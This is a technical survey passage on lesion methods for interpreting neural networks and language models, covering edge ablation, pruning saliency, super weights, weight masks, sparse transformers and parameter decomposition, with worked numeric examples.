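In the example, everything that flows from $h$ to $y$ passes through the outgoing weight of 3, so the weight and the edge are the same thing. They are different in a transformer. In GPT-2 small, for instance, an attention head A in an early layer writes to the residual stream through a matrix of 49,152 weights, and a head B in a later layer reads the stream through its own matrices.

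None of these weights belongs only to the edge from A to B. Deleting A's output weights cuts A off from all later components, and deleting B's input weights cuts B off from all earlier ones. To lesion just this edge, the analyst subtracts A's output from B's copy of the stream and adds a replacement value. Every other component still gets A's real output.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* defines an edge by its sender, its receiver and which of the receiver's inputs the sender supplies. An attention head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values. The queries and keys determine how much weight each earlier token gets, and the values supply the content that the head moves. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if these inputs are counted separately and the token embeddings are treated as one sender, compared with about 124 million parameters. An edge lesion is a structural lesion restricted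 to one route, so it requires the same decisions about replacement values and tokens.

Path patching applies this idea to a chosen route. Suppose the prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", and the analyst suspects that A passes information about the names to B. The analyst runs the model on this prompt and on a version with other names, and stores the components' outputs. The analyst then recomputes B, using A's contribution from the altered prompt and everything else from the original, and runs the rest of the model with B's new output. The change in the answer measures the effect of the information about the names that travels from A through B.

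ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) searches for important edges without a prior guess about which ones matter. It starts at the model's output and works backwards. At each component it cuts the incoming edges one at a time, usually by substituting values from an altered prompt. It leaves an edge cut if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, and otherwise restores it. Earlier cuts stay in place during later tests, so the result can depend on the order of the tests. If two edges can each compensate for the loss of the other, ACDC may cut whichever it tests first and then keep the other.

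Edge Pruning, a later method, evaluates all the edges together. It gives each edge a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of the edge's values from the original and altered prompts. Training adjusts these numbers, but not the model's weights, to preserve the model's output with as few edges as possible. The method then rounds each number to 0 or 1. With either method, the circuit can leave out routes that a circuit of whole components has to include, which affects how faithful the circuit is.

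### Estimating the cost of deleting a weight

Deleting every weight of GPT-2 small in turn would take years, and the problem is older than language models. Le Cun and colleagues defined a parameter's saliency as the change in training error when it is deleted, and regarded measuring it directly as too laborious even for their small network. They estimated it instead. If each parameter $u_i$ changes by $\delta u_i$, the error changes by

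$$\delta E = \sum_i g_i\,\delta u_i + \tfrac12 \sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta u_i^2 + \tfrac12 \sum_{i \neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta u_i\,\delta u_j + \dots$$

Here $g_i$ is the slope of the error with respect to $u_i$, $h_{ii}$ is its curvature, and $h_{ij}$ expresses how parameters $i$ and $j$ interact. Le Cun and colleagues made three approximations:

- Training has converged, so all the slopes are zero.
- The effects of deleting several parameters add up, so the interaction terms drop out.
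- The error is nearly quadratic, so the higher terms, shown as dots, drop out.

Deleting parameter $k$ means changing it by $-u_k$, which leaves

$$s_k = \tfrac12\, h_{kk}\, u_k^2$$

Deleting a small weight can therefore raise the error more than deleting a large one, if the error curves more steeply around the small weight. In the digit recogniser, deleting the least salient parameters first raised the error much less than deleting the smallest first. The predicted error agreed well with the actual error for up to about 800 deletions, or about 30% of the parameters. After that, the neglected terms became too large for the prediction to be accurate.

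The neuron in the worked example shows the problem with interactions. Suppose the correct output for (1, 1) is 6 and the error is $\tfrac12(y-6)^2$. The curvature of the error is then 9 with respect to each incoming weight and the bias.

| Deleted | $y$ | Actual rise in error | Sum of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Second weight | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Bias | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
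| Both weights | 3 | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| Both weights and the bias | 0 | 18 | 27 |

The scores are exactly right when one weight is deleted, but their sums are wrong when weights are deleted together. Deleting the first weight lowers $y$ by 6 and deleting the second raises it by 3, so the two errors partly cancel when both are deleted. Adding up the scores of a neuron's weights therefore can't replace lesioning the neuron.

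Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, found strong interactions in every problem they examined. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, keeps the interaction terms and lets the remaining weights adjust after each deletion. The cost of deleting weight $w_q$ becomes

$$L_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of all second derivatives. They tested it on a nine-weight network trained to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Removing the smallest weight, or the weight with the lowest saliency by the simpler formula, left a network that could not learn the task even with more training. Optimal Brain Surgeon chose a different weight and adjusted the others, and the network made no errors.

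This is a better way to shrink a network, but it doesn't measure the effect of a lesion. In the worked example, an analyst who deletes the second weight can restore $y$ to 6 by lowering the bias to 0, so the loss on that input doesn't increase. Without that adjustment, it increases by 4.5. A low $L_q$ means the other weights could be adjusted to compensate for removing $w_q$, but the network as trained may still rely on $w_q$.

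*S$^3$* (2026) extends both formulas from single weights to blocks of weights, such as all the weights of one component. Its block version of the simpler formula still adds up the separate saliencies, so it would give 27 for the weights and bias of the neuron in the worked example. For a lesion without adjustment, the formula $\tfrac12 w_B^{\top} H_{BB}\, w_B$ includes the interactions inside the block and gives the correct value, 18. Here $w_B$ lists the weights in the block and $H_{BB}$ holds their second derivatives.

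The other approximations also need checking before anyone uses these estimates in a lesion analysis. At a minimum of the training error, the slopes are zero and no deletion can reduce the error, but neither holds for a narrower task. Silencing neuron 3 in the digit network raised accuracy on the fives, an improvement the simple saliency formula cannot predict. An estimate for a score on one task should therefore keep the slope term, which makes it $-g_k u_k + \tfrac12 h_{kk}u_k^2$.

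*Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) points out that these methods also assume a change small enough that the curvature stays constant. Setting a large weight to zero breaks this assumption, so the survey suggests removing weights gradually or recomputing the curvature along the way. Researchers usually approximate the curvature too. According to *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020), the full matrix is intractable even for small networks, and researchers use the generalised Gauss–Newton approximation instead.

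### The weight that ruins a language model

Deleting a single weight from a large model usually makes almost no difference, but a few weights are exceptions. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) deleted one weight out of roughly seven billion in Llama-7B. They compared this with deleting the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which were larger than that one. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks, where guessing scores about 30%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting each token.

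| Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| Without the 7,000 other weights | 69.22% | 6.08 |
| Without the super weight | 35.14% | 1,211 |

Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigned "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

The super weight is in the output matrix of the third layer's MLP block, where it is one of the numbers in a single neuron's vector $w_i$. That neuron has an unusually large activity at one token, and the product of this activity and the weight adds a huge value to one position in the stream. The value then stays the same size through the later layers, whatever the prompt. Silencing the neuron would remove the same product, so it would probably cause a collapse too. Only lesioning the weight shows that the collapse comes from one of the neuron's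 outgoing connections.

Yu and colleagues use this mechanism to find super weights without a search. They run one prompt and look for a layer where this matrix has an extreme input and an extreme output. The positions of the two extremes give the weight's row and column. They found one to six super weights in each model they examined.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the deletions in five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. Perplexity rose enormously in all five. In OLMo-7B it rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A model can still do well at choosing the most likely of a few fixed answers after damage that ruins its free text, so a multiple-choice score alone would have understated the damage.

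Subramanian and colleagues deleted the two largest weights in each of five further models and saw almost no change. They conclude that the phenomenon is not universal, but their evidence is weak because they did not look for activation spikes in those models. The experiment does show that a weight's size does not reliably predict the effect of deleting it. The largest weights in one Qwen model were bigger than those in OLMo-1B, but deleting them made no difference.

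In a test of whether the spikes depend on the prompt, the same nine weight positions in OLMo-1B produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 text samples. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports a similar concentration at the much coarser level of experts, a very small number of which are pivotal to the model's computation.

A super weight is necessary for nearly everything the model does, so deleting it is uninformative about any particular ability. Like the transistors whose removal stopped all three games, it would appear in every task's list of important units. An analyst who scores single weights should either identify super weights first and exclude them, or compare each deletion's effect on the chosen task with its effect on unrelated text.

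### Testing for modules with weight masks

Single weights rarely matter enough to score individually, so some researchers search for sets of them. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, look for the set of weights that a network needs for one function. They argue that neurons are the wrong unit for this because a neuron can only pass signals along. Two functions may send signals through the same neuron but do their computation with entirely different weights.

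Their method freezes the trained weights and learns a mask that keeps or deletes each one:

$$w_i' = w_i\, b_i, \qquad b_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

Every weight starts with a 90% chance of being kept. Training on the chosen task then raises or lowers these chances, with a penalty for keeping weights that the task does not need. Weights that end with a chance above one half are kept, and the rest are removed. The mask has to be binary because intermediate values could rescale weights and turn the network into a different one. Even with a binary mask, the search picks from an enormous number of subnetworks, and the one it selects may do the task differently from the intact network.

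A partial check is to invert the mask, which deletes the selected weights and keeps the rest. Csordás and colleagues did this with networks trained to add two separate pairs of two-digit numbers and output only the last two digits of each sum. The same addition procedure could have worked for both pairs. In a recurrent network, the mask for the first pair gave 100% accuracy on that pair and 1% on the other, which is chance. The inverted mask gave 2% on the first pair and 100% on the second. The network had learned addition twice, with almost no necessary weights in common. A feedforward network separated the pairs less cleanly, scoring 20% on the first pair and 94% on the second under the inverted mask.

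They applied the same idea to image classifiers by training masks on all classes but one. Accuracy on the missing class dropped sharply, while accuracy on the others barely fell, even though they had protected the output layer. After they removed "airplane", the network tended to label airplanes as birds or ships, which often appear against a similar blue background. These errors gave a clue to what the remaining weights detect that a drop in overall accuracy would not have given.

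Masks can also test whether a network uses a general rule. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. They then learned a mask on examples that included "jump" only by itself but other commands in many combinations. If the network had one rule for "twice", the masked network should still have handled "jump twice". It did poorly, and in the recurrent network the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for the jump move. The network apparently used those weights for particular combinations. A neuron lesion would have missed this, because the network needed the output neuron for jumping both when "jump" appeared by itself and when it was combined with other words.

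Inversion works best when two functions use separate weights. If they share some, deleting everything the first function needs also harms the second, and the result no longer shows how many of the second function's weights belong to it alone.

### Networks with few connections

Testing individual connections becomes practical when there are few of them. A neuron in an MLP block of GPT-2 small has 1,536 weights, 768 incoming and 768 outgoing. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a paper from OpenAI, reduces the number of connections by setting all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every training update. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

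They trained these models on Python code and looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons detect the opening mark and its type, and two channels of one attention head carry this information to the end of the string. These four components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. An analyst could delete each of the 41 connections separately, and then each of the 820 pairs, in a few minutes.

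OpenAI's researchers did not run that test. They call a nonzero weight an "edge", but their lesions froze nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, at their average activation over the training data. Freezing every node outside a circuit preserved performance on the task, while freezing the few nodes inside it severely harmed performance. This is more direct evidence for the choice of nodes than for the role of each weight.

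Understanding another circuit did make it possible to predict how the model would behave on new inputs. The model measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding tokens, so a long list should dilute the signal. The model failed on long lists as predicted, and so did dense models of similar ability.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. But one weight can take part in several circuits and contribute differently to each, so its lesion score should be measured separately for each task.

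Sparse models, however, are very inefficient to train and run, and OpenAI's researchers consider them unlikely to match the most capable models. They found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They also trained a sparse model to accompany an existing dense one, with layers that translate between the two, but these results are preliminary. A lesion in the sparse model is evidence about the dense model only to the extent that the translation is accurate.

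### How and how strongly to disturb a unit

Whether a lesion removes neurons or weights, the researcher must also choose what replaces them. For neurons, this choice can affect performance more than the loss of information does. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* separates two reasons why performance falls. A replacement value deletes what the unit computed about the input, but it can also distort what later components compute, either by resembling the unit's output for some other input or by conflicting with their other inputs. The paper calls the second effect spoofing.

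Its remedy is to replace the unit's output with the constant that does the least damage on the task:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{loss with the unit's output set to } a\big]$$

No other replacement that ignores the input can give a lower average loss. A fixed value such as zero or the mean is one of the candidates for $a$, and the expected loss from a randomly drawn value is the average of the losses from the constants it could take. Any extra loss under another such replacement must therefore come from spoofing.

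When GPT-2 small completed the sentence about Mary and John, the loss from replacing a component's output with the best constant was, for the median head or MLP block, 11% of the loss from using zero, 18% of the loss from using resampled values and 33% of the loss from using the mean. Most of the harm from the usual lesions therefore came from spoofing. The choice of replacement also changed the ranking of components. The ranking from prompts with altered names had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from the best constant and 0.59 with the ranking from zero.

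Finding the constant takes a separate optimisation for each unit and task. The constant can also supply whatever the inputs have in common. If every prompt in a task has the same answer, the constant may help to produce that answer, and the unit will then look less important than it is. Using prompts with varied answers reduces this problem.

Lesions can also be partial. In *Who Does What?*, Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin introduced an algorithm that estimates each neuron's contribution from a small set of lesions and predicts performance under other lesions. In small evolved networks that control simulated agents, the contributions and the accuracy of the predictions depended strongly on how a lesion disrupted a neuron's activity. Informational lesioning, developed in 2003 by Keinan and others, makes the lesion's strength adjustable by treating a lesioned neuron as a noisy channel.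 Weaker lesions gave more accurate predictions, and as the strength approached zero, the contributions approached stable values that reflect each neuron's importance in normal operation.

However, a weak lesion can miss an effect that a full one reveals. On the input (0, 2), the worked neuron's sum is −1, so $y$ is 0. Shrinking the second weight by 10% leaves the sum below zero, so $y$ stays at 0. Deleting the weight raises the sum to 1 and $y$ to 3. The weak lesion shows that small changes to this weight do not matter on this input, but it does not show the effect of deleting the weight. Analysts who want to know how the intact network works have reason to prefer weak lesions, but they need a full lesion to support a claim about removing a unit.

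Zeroing a weight also involves choosing a replacement value, although analysts rarely treat it that way. It removes the connection's average signal along with the variation. If $x_2$ averages 1 in the worked example, the analyst can keep the connection's average effect by deleting the second weight and lowering the bias from 1 to 0. Then $y$ stays at 6 on (1, 1) and falls from 9 to 6 on (1, 0). This lesion measures only what the network gains from changes in $x_2$.

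The distinction matters for super weights. When Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight but restored the huge value it normally produces, average accuracy rose from 35% to 50%, recovering about 42% of the loss. Since that value is the same for every prompt, this part of the damage came from removing a constant that later layers depend on, not from losing information about the prompt.

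## Using learned pieces of the weights as units

A single weight is easy to pick out, but it may not correspond to a single computation, since a computation may use thousands of weights and share some of them with other computations. Parameter decomposition looks for better units by splitting the weights into a sum of learned pieces, called parameter components. An analyst lesions a component by subtracting it from the weights.

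Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* and illustrated it with the fact that the sky is blue. They argue that even if a network stores this fact in many neurons across several layers, a single combination of weight values implements it. Subtracting that combination should change the output when the network uses the fact and not otherwise.

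### One matrix, many splits

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, whose weight matrix is the sum of two pieces:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}}_{P_1} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}}_{P_2}$$

The table gives the layer's output on three inputs after four lesions.

| Lesion | Input (1, 1) | Input (1, −1) | Input (1, 0) |
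|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 2) | (2, −2) | (2, 0) |
| Remove $P_1$ | (0, 0) | (2, −2) | (1, −1) |
| Remove $P_2$ | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Set the top-left weight to zero | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | (0, 0) |
| Set the bottom-right weight to zero | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

On the input (1, 1), removing $P_2$ leaves the output unchanged, even though it changes all four weights and turns both zeros into ones. Setting either non-zero weight to zero changes the output. An analyst who lesions weights would report that this input needs both non-zero weights, while an analyst who lesions pieces would report that it needs only one of the two pieces. The input (1, 0) needs fewer weights than pieces, because both pieces are necessary but the bottom-right weight is not.

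Any two directions at right angles give another way to split the same matrix into two pieces, and it can also be split into three or more. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) point out in *Weights Read and Write Features* that the weights alone do not determine which split corresponds to what the model does. That also depends on the inputs. If the layer mostly receives inputs along (1, 1) and (1, −1), then $P_1$ and $P_2$ describe it compactly, with one piece per input. If it mostly receives (1, 0) and (0, 1), the single weights give the compact description. If inputs arrive from every direction, no split is better than another, and the natural unit is the whole matrix.

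### What the pieces have to satisfy

A decomposition also needs criteria for comparing splits. Braun and colleagues began with three, and the current version of the method has four:

- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- The network needs few of them on any one input.
- Each piece is simple.
- The pieces that an input does not need can be removed in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the output.

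Without the first requirement, training could find a different network that gives the same outputs, and without the third, the whole network could count as one piece. Splitting the network into neurons satisfies the first requirement, but Braun and colleagues reject this split because it describes the network at needless length in terms of polysemantic parts.

In recent versions, each piece belongs to one weight matrix and has rank one, meaning it is the product of two lists of numbers, $u$ and $v$. On an input $x$, it adds $(v \cdot x)\,u$ to the matrix's output, so it responds only to the input's component along $v$ and changes the output only along $u$. For $P_1$, both lists are (1, 1). On the input (1, 1), $v \cdot x$ is 2, so the piece adds (2, 2). A neuron's outgoing weights also form a rank-one piece, so lesioning a neuron is a special case of removing such a piece.

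Testing every combination of pieces on every input would take far too many runs. Instead, a second network learns to estimate the importance $g_c$ of each piece $c$ at each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). Training then lesions the pieces by multiplying each one by a strength $m_c$:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

A piece with importance 1 keeps its full strength, while a piece with importance 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1. On the input (1, 1), $P_2$ should have importance 0. Giving it a strength of 0.5 changes the weights to 1.5 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, but the output is still (2, 2). Training adjusts the pieces and the importance estimates together, penalising any change in the network's output and any importance above zero.

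Because a piece's strength varies from token to token, an analyst can remove its output at one token, or at every token by subtracting the piece from the weights.

### From estimates to worst-case lesions

The method has gone through three main versions, known by their acronyms.

| Version | What a piece is | How it finds what an input needs | Lesions during training | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
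| APD, January 2025 | Values for all the network's weights | Gradient estimates | All but a preset number of pieces removed | Toy networks |
| SPD, June 2025 | A rank-one part of one matrix | Learned importance | Random, partial | Toy networks |
| VPD, April 2026 | A rank-one part of one matrix | Learned importance | Random and worst-case, partial | A small language model |

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, with small errors. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) explain in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* why it was hard to apply to larger networks. Every piece took up as much memory as the whole network. The analyst also had to choose in advance how many pieces an input should need, and the method found the right pieces only within a narrow range of settings. It ranked pieces by gradients, which often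 predict a lesion's effect poorly.

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) addresses the memory problem by using rank-one pieces. A 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million weights, while a rank-one piece of it takes only 3,840 numbers. SPD replaces both the gradients and the preset number with learned estimates of importance, and tests those estimates with random partial lesions. But a mechanism that spans several layers, or has a rank above one, is now split into several pieces that someone has to group.

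In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) added lesions chosen to do as much damage as possible, and called the resulting method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). The method also penalises pieces that are active on many inputs, because a rank-one piece can still combine unrelated computations. Any difference between the original matrix and the sum of its pieces goes into a residual piece, so that together they add up exactly to the original. The residual's importance is always zero, so the network has to work without it.

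Random lesions can miss combinations of pieces whose removal would change the output a lot. Suppose the importance estimates label 100 pieces as removable on some input. Fifty of them each raise the output by 0.1, and the other fifty each lower it by 0.1. Removing all 100 changes nothing, because their effects cancel. Giving each a random strength typically changes the output by about 0.3, because most of the random changes cancel. Removing only the fifty that lower the output raises it by 5. Training finds such combinations by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the strengths in the direction that most increases the change in output.

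Bushnaq and colleagues show how much this matters with the prompt "The princess lost", after which their model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. They searched twice for the smallest set of pieces that would keep this prediction likely, once with all the other pieces removed completely and once under random and worst-case lesions. They then tested both sets with all three kinds of lesion.

| Lesion of all other pieces | Probability of "her" with 6 pieces | Probability of "her" with 150 pieces |
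|---|---|---|
| Complete removal | 89.5% | 100% |
| Random partial lesions | 96.9% | 99.9% |
| Worst-case partial lesions | below 0.05% | 44.3% |

Of the six pieces, four pass on to the next token the information that a princess is female, and two detect the verb "lost" and favour a pronoun. The six are sufficient when all the other pieces are removed, and they also work for "The lady lost". But they give "her" a higher probability than the intact model does, which suggests that something is missing. Some of the remaining pieces favour other words, and the six do not suppress those pieces. Random lesions barely help to find the missing pieces. A search that used only random lesions selected 14 pieces, which failed the worst-case test as badly as the six did.

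A second prompt, "< u , v", allows a comparison with an ordinary lesion. The intact model predicts the closing bracket with a probability of 54.7%. Removing the second layer's attention output pieces at the last token lowers this to 1.5%, so the model depends on them. But if all the pieces not selected for this prompt are already gone, the same removal has no effect. If the unselected pieces are instead given worst-case lesions, the probability falls to 2.1%, close to the result in the intact model. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much earlier research on circuits has underestimated how many parts a task involves, because it removed everything outside the circuit at once.

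However, the worst-case test has no natural stopping point. On the full decomposition, 20 steps of search produced a divergence of 0.83 from the original predictions (0 means identical), 80 steps produced 3.8, and 160 steps produced 25. Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. With thousands of pieces, a long enough search can combine effects that are individually negligible. The number of pieces that count as necessary therefore depends on how long the search runs, and an analyst who reports that number should also report the number of steps.

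### A language model in ten thousand pieces

The model in these examples is a four-layer, 67-million-parameter transformer that Bushnaq and colleagues trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices but not its token embeddings. The method could use up to 38,912 pieces but used about 10,000, fewer than the model's 12,288 MLP neurons. On average, processing a token required 205 of them, or about 2%.

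The next table shows how well the model predicts text when only some of the pieces remain. The last column expresses the loss as the percentage of training the original model had completed when it predicted equally well.

| Pieces in use | Loss | Stage of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the residual | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
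| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A model made only of the needed pieces predicts no better than the original did after an eighth of its training, even though the differences in loss look small. This reduced model has already lost some of the original's abilities, so an analyst should subtract pieces from the intact weights instead.

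Bushnaq and colleagues compared the pieces with transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that reproduce an MLP block's output from its input using many mostly inactive features. When all four MLP blocks were replaced, the pieces gave a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active units, under all three ways of counting units. The comparison favoured the pieces, though, because they were trained to target the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to target each block's output. The advantage disappeared when both had the same objective, but the pieces still depended less on which training objective was used.

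The learned pieces had a clearer advantage over transcoders when the size of the dictionary changed. Transcoders with eight times as many features used nearly all of them, often by splitting broad features into narrower ones. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use (those active at least once per million tokens) stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. They attribute this to the partial lesions. If training split one mechanism into many narrow copies and labelled only one as needed, the lesions would switch some of the others back on, and the output would be too large. Although the number of units no longer grows with the size of the dictionary, the analyst still has to choose the penalties.

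### One behaviour in several heads

The decomposition also gives a reason to doubt that attention heads are good units. Each layer of the model has six heads, and one head in the second layer places about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Researchers would normally call it a previous-token head and lesion it as one unit.

In this layer, one piece of the query weights and one piece of the key weights are active on nearly every token, and together they increase attention to recent tokens. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference. The behaviour therefore comes from a pair of pieces that spans several heads.

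The same query piece also matches a key piece that is active mainly on punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pairing directs attention to the boundaries between phrases, again in most heads, including the one that looks like a previous-token head. Lesioning that head would remove only part of each behaviour, because other heads also contribute to both. Lesioning the query piece would also affect both behaviours, but lesioning one of the key pieces would separate them better.

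Every query and key piece in this layer had weights in more than one head. Bushnaq and colleagues treat that as only weak evidence of distributed computation, since a piece can have weights in a head that contribute nothing. The removal experiment is stronger evidence, although it measured where the heads attend, not what the model predicts.

### Decomposing for one task

Decomposing even this small model took a lot of compute, and frontier models would require scaling up the method by several orders of magnitude. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce the compute needed by decomposing only the parts of the weights that the network uses on a chosen set of inputs.

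Training on those inputs alone does not work well. For the matrix $W$, if (1, 1) were the only input, any matrix that maps it to (2, 2) would qualify as the needed piece, including one with 2s in the left column and 0s in the right. Subtracting $P_1$ from $W$ leaves the output on (1, −1) at (2, −2), but subtracting this alternative changes it to (0, −4). Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore train on two streams of text. On the target inputs, the pieces have to reproduce the output by themselves. On ordinary text, the rest of each matrix stays switched on as one large catch-all piece, and the penalty on importance discourages interference from the small pieces.

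They applied this to CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, in the same four-layer model. The decomposition took about 7% as much computation as the full one and found 1,638 pieces. A model made of only these pieces stayed close to the original on CSS (a divergence of about 0.6) but not on any other language they tested (2 or more). In English, it tended to repeat "the". Many of the 1,638 pieces also serve other languages, so removing them all would not be a lesion of CSS alone. Vigouroux and Sharkey instead selected pieces that were rarely active elsewhere, and removing those harmed the model's performance on CSS but not on the other languages.

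The choice of inputs also affects granularity. For the two prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", the targeted method found 77 pieces, while the full decomposition of the same model uses 1,708. One cause is that the targeted method can merge two pieces that always act together on the target inputs. Separating them requires inputs on which only one is active.

Learned decompositions can also hide backup mechanisms. Suppose a network has two mechanisms for a task, either of which is enough, like neurons A and B in the first column of the earlier table. The penalty on importance then favours labelling one of them as removable. Worst-case lesions do not expose this mistake because they never touch the mechanism labelled as needed. While that mechanism is intact, changing the strength of the other has no effect on the output. The lesions therefore miss hidden backups, although they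 do reveal hidden pieces that cancel each other. Targeted decomposition makes the problem worse by putting the backup in the catch-all piece, where nobody would look for it.

Vigouroux and Sharkey propose a test that removes a piece from the full model and, separately, from a circuit that contains only the active pieces. If the removal does much more harm in the circuit, an inactive piece was probably compensating for the loss in the full model. They flagged a piece if removing it increased the divergence by less than 0.1 in the full model and by more than 0.2 in the circuit.

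As a control, they trained a toy network to copy a number, randomly switching off one of its two attention layers so that each layer learned the task. The test flagged many of that network's attention pieces, as it should have. In the 12-layer model they had decomposed, it flagged none for the numpy and pandas prompts but some for CSS. The test works only when the compensation is almost complete, so it applies to a small fraction of pieces, and a piece that isn't flagged may still have a backup. This matters most for someone who wants to delete a piece of knowledge, because a backup could restore it.

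### Larger models

Cao and colleagues tried VPD on one matrix in each of three pretrained models and found it did poorly on the two larger ones. Their alternative, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), ties each rank-one piece to one learned feature of the model's activations, similar to a sparse-autoencoder feature. Each piece is active only when its feature is active. Training compares the pieces' combined output with the matrix's output, not with the model's final predictions.

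They measured interpretability with an intruder test. A language model is given four passages in which one piece is active and a fifth in which a different piece is active, and must pick the odd one out. Random guessing would give a score of 0.20. The last column excludes passages in which the importance of a VPD piece was 0.1 or less, a filter that Bushnaq and colleagues had found helpful.

| Model | ASPD | VPD | VPD, filtered |
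|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

Adding both the local training signal and the filter to VPD raised its scores on the larger models to 0.38 and 0.34. This supports the claim that the final output provides a weak training signal for a single matrix deep inside a large model. However, these results come from developers of a competing method and do not show how VPD would perform on all of a large model's matrices at once.

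ASPD omits the training terms for two of the four requirements: that the pieces add up to the original weights, and that unneeded pieces can be removed in any combination. Cao and colleagues found that adding these terms to a similar method made it worse, although they still think removability in any combination is valuable. Omitting the removability term affects how a lesion can be interpreted. ASPD switches a piece off at tokens where its feature is inactive, but subtracting the piece from the weights removes it at every token, and training does not test whether this is harmless.

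To measure the side effects, they chose a feature from a separate sparse autoencoder, deleted the pieces with the largest estimated effect on it, and calculated what share of the total change in features occurred in the chosen one. In Qwen-3-8B, this share was 6.7 times as large as after deleting random pieces, compared with 0.9 times for VPD. But the share was still only about 5%, so most of the change occurred in other features.

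Cao and colleagues then decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces, 12 times the number of MLP neurons in the model. Storing the pieces takes about a billion numbers, compared with 85 million weights in the original matrices. About 2,300 pieces are active at each token. Lesioning every piece individually on 1,000 prompts would take five days at the speed assumed earlier for neurons, so the researchers ranked the pieces by estimated effect and lesioned only a few.

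They looked for the known mechanism that completes a version of the Mary and John sentence in which John's name is repeated. One of its attention heads attends to the repeated name so that later heads avoid it. In the decomposition, they found a query piece and a key piece for this behaviour, and removing both from the weights greatly weakened that attention. Other pieces were coarser than the researchers had hoped. In an earlier head, one piece represented "the token after a name", where the mechanism should need "the token after John". Having very many pieces therefore doesn't guarantee that each is fine enough for the claim.

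### Whether the pieces exist

A decomposition always returns some set of pieces, so their adding up to the weights is not evidence that the network computes with them. Braun and colleagues say they are looking for a network's mechanisms "if such mechanisms exist". Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input. If it did, it would have no separable parts to find. In toy networks, researchers can compare the pieces with mechanisms they already know, but nobody has a known set of mechanisms for a language model.

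Repeating the decomposition from another random start is a partial check. For the four-layer model, the best-matching pieces from two full runs had an average similarity of 0.51 in the directions they read and 0.48 in the directions they write, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The targeted runs on the numpy and pandas prompts agreed more closely, especially in the directions the pieces read.

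Two runs can disagree without either having failed. Vigouroux and Sharkey discuss a toy network that passes two numbers through a matrix that leaves them unchanged. With inputs from all directions, the decomposition returns two pieces that are always active, and only their sum is meaningful. The matrix $W$ would behave the same way, so one run might return $P_1$ and $P_2$ and another the two single weights, and both would be correct. If two pieces are always active together, the analyst should lesion them together before attaching any meaning to either.

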